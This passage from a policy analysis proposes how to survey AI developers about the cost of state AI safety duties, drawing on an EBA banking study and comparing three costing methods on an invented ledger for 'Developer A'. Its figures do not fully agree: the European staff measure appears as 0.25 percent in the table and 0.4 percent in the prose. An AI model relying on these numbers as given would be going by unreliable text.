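Banking offers a precedent for asking about one duty at a time. The European Banking Authority (EBA) sets common rules for the reports that banks send to their supervisors. For its *Study of the Cost of Compliance with Supervisory Reporting Requirements* (2021), the EBA asked banks which reports were expensive and supervisors which ones they used. The questionnaire for banks, outlined in the EBA's *Cost of compliance study*, covered costs, benefits and the savings that banks expected from specific changes.

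With both sets of answers, officials could look for costly reports that few supervisors read. The EBA made 25 recommendations, including a review of which banks had to file the least-used reports and how often. It estimated that the recommendations together could cut reporting costs by up to 15 to 24 percent, and said it would carry out most of them itself.

The study has weaknesses that an AI survey would share. Many banks struggled to isolate the cost of particular reports, a problem the pandemic made worse. The savings are forecasts, and the EBA had a target to meet because legislators had asked for recommendations that would save small banks 10 to 20 percent. Supervisors may also overrate the reports they have asked for. Still, unlike CFIB's survey, the study includes evidence from the people who use the information.

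The next table lists proposed questions that nobody has tested yet on AI developers. A firm would answer them separately for the framework, transparency reports, evaluations, incident monitoring and reports, summaries of internal risk, registration and the audit.

| Subject | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Cost | "For the last time you did this work, how many hours did each type of employee spend on it? What did you pay for outside help, computing and equipment? How often did you do it this year?" |
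| Baseline | "What did you spend on this work in the year before the law applied? If the law ended for you and your competitors, which parts would you stop within a year?" |
| Overlap | "Which other laws, contracts or standards required the same work? If only this law ended, how much would you save?" |
| Cheapest equivalent | "What is the cheapest way you know to give the recipient the same information or protection? What would it cost? Does the law prevent you from doing it that way?" |
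| Findings | "Did this work reveal a problem you didn't know about? What did you change? Would you have found the problem anyway, and when?" |
| Delay | "Did a release wait for this work after everything else was ready? For how many days?" |

The baseline questions mention competitors because a developer might keep testing if it alone were exempt but cut back if its rivals did. Answers about a world without the law are guesses, so the survey should ask for supporting documents, such as a budget from before the law passed.

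Developers could still argue about what belongs in the baseline. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) discusses a similar problem with laws that apply only to models above a certain development cost or amount of computing, which give developers a reason to count as little as possible. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. That figure leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, another model whose outputs the developer used to train V3.

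They would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the thresholds don't discourage it. Because they acknowledge that such work is hard to separate from work that makes a model more capable, they would require an itemised report with a justification that an auditor could check. A compliance survey would give developers another reason to call a test "safety work". The label would lower the cost that counts toward a threshold, and it would also make the law look more expensive if the survey treated all safety work as compliance. The survey should therefore ask whether the firm would have run the test without the law, whatever the firm calls it.

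The question about the cheapest equivalent comes closest to measuring red tape. It asks firms to name something specific that a regulator can examine, rather than a percentage. The final part asks whether the law prevents the cheaper way, because firms don't always comply efficiently. Eichfelder and Schorn (2012), in *Tax Compliance Costs*, found that small German businesses in particular used too little outside help, though paying for more would have reduced their costs. If a small AI company spends €100,000 on work that a consultant would do for €60,000, the extra €40,000 is the firm's own inefficiency. It would be red tape only if a rule required the company to do the work itself with no public benefit.

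Firms have a reason to leave the findings question blank, because admitting to a serious fault could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. A blank answer also wouldn't prove that the work was useless, since the prospect of an audit can prevent faults. The answers would be most useful for comparing duties. If ten developers reported that evaluations had revealed 40 problems and quarterly summaries none, officials would know to examine the summaries first.

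The survey could end with CFIB's own question about what percentage of the burden could be removed, after the manager has gone through every piece of work. Comparing that percentage with the specific savings the same manager named would directly test CFIB's method, and the extra question would take each firm about a minute.

### Checking the answers

Time records are the best check on staff hours. A developer could ask a few dozen employees to log their compliance work for two ordinary weeks and for the weeks around a model release, then compare the logs with their managers' estimates. Detailed questions might not bring the estimates closer to the logs. Lees cites a study in which giving public officials a detailed list of activities made their answers match their time diaries less closely.

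Invoices can confirm what a developer paid auditors, lawyers and contractors, and cloud bills can confirm some of its computing costs. The Illinois auditors could report how many hours they worked and how many of the developer's employees they interviewed, which would show whether the developer's figure was plausible. They would be less reliable on the value of their findings, because they sell audits.

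Regulators know how many reports they received and how often they asked for more information. The survey should also ask them what they did with each type of report, as the EBA did. Developers wouldn't necessarily know whether any official in Illinois had opened the quarterly summaries, or whether a summary had led to an inspection.

The laws' start dates make it worth repeating the survey every year:

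| Year covered | State duties in force |
|---|---|
| 2026 | California's |
| 2027 | California's, all of New York's, and the Illinois duties other than the framework and audit |
| 2028 | All three states' duties, including the first Illinois audits |
| 2029 | The same, with auditors and developers in their second year |

Comparing compliance costs in 2027 and 2028 would give a rough estimate of how much the audit and the Illinois framework duty added. The estimate would probably be too low, because developers will start preparing for the audit in 2027, which will raise that year's costs. A survey that began with 2026 would capture most of the preparation. The 2029 results would show how much of the first year's cost came from inexperience.

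Costs will also rise for reasons unrelated to the audit, and there is no good comparison group, because the audit covers every large frontier developer that does business under the Illinois law. Researchers could instead compare spending on work the audit examines with spending on work it doesn't. If Developer A's spending on evaluations and on incident monitoring, which the audit doesn't examine, both rose by 20 percent in 2028, the company's growth would be a more likely explanation than the audit. If spending on evaluations rose by 50 percent and on monitoring by 20 percent, the audit might have led the company to run tests it had promised but neglected.

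The survey should keep the same questions and the same rules for handling unusual answers every year. When a change is unavoidable, the researchers should publish the results under both the old and new versions so that readers don't mistake a change in method for a change in cost. Readers of CFIB's 2024 report could make that mistake.

### Three methods applied to Developer A

CFIB's method, the European Investment Bank's and the duty-by-duty questionnaire would give very different results for Developer A's invented ledger:

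| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFIB's red-tape share | 28% × $10.0 million | $2.8 million of red tape |
| European staff measure | $2.5 million ÷ $1 billion | 0.25% of revenue |
| Duty by duty | Cost of duplicate state filings | $0.5 million established as avoidable |

The 28 percent is the average answer that a few dozen large Canadian firms gave about regulation in general. It uses no data from Developer A's ledger, so the method would give the same $2.8 million whether the audit was excellent or worthless.

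The $2.8 million also includes a share of work that the company would do without the laws. Developer A's baseline is $5.6 million, and 28 percent of that is about $1.6 million, which the company would still spend if the laws were repealed. The remaining $1.2 million is 28 percent of the attributable cost.

The European measure gives a low figure because it counts only staff. At 0.4 percent, Developer A would appear to have a lighter burden than the average large firm in the EU, although its full cost is 1 percent of revenue. The measure also doesn't separate waste from other costs, so it can't be used to check either of the other results.

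The duty-by-duty figure is the smallest because it includes a cost only if somebody has identified a cheaper way to comply and the recipients agree that they would lose nothing. For the duplicate filings, Developer A can show what its lawyers charge, and officials in the three states can say whether one shared report would give them the same information. Nobody can yet answer the same questions about the audit, so the figure excludes its $2.0 million, but that doesn't mean the audit is worth the money.

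New evidence would change the estimate of avoidable cost. If the first audits showed that $0.6 million of the fee had paid for repeating outside tests whose results the auditor could safely have used, the estimate would rise to $1.1 million. CFIB's method would still give $2.8 million, and the European measure would still give 0.25 percent.

A successful reform would also affect each method's estimate differently. If the three states agreed on one filing and saved Developer A the whole $0.5 million, its bill would fall to $9.5 million. The duty-by-duty figure, excluding the invented audit saving, would fall to zero until somebody identified more waste. The European measure wouldn't change, because it doesn't count the outside lawyers. CFIB's method would still classify 28 percent of the bill, or $2.7 million, as red tape, unless the next survey of Canadian firms happened to produce a lower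 percentage.
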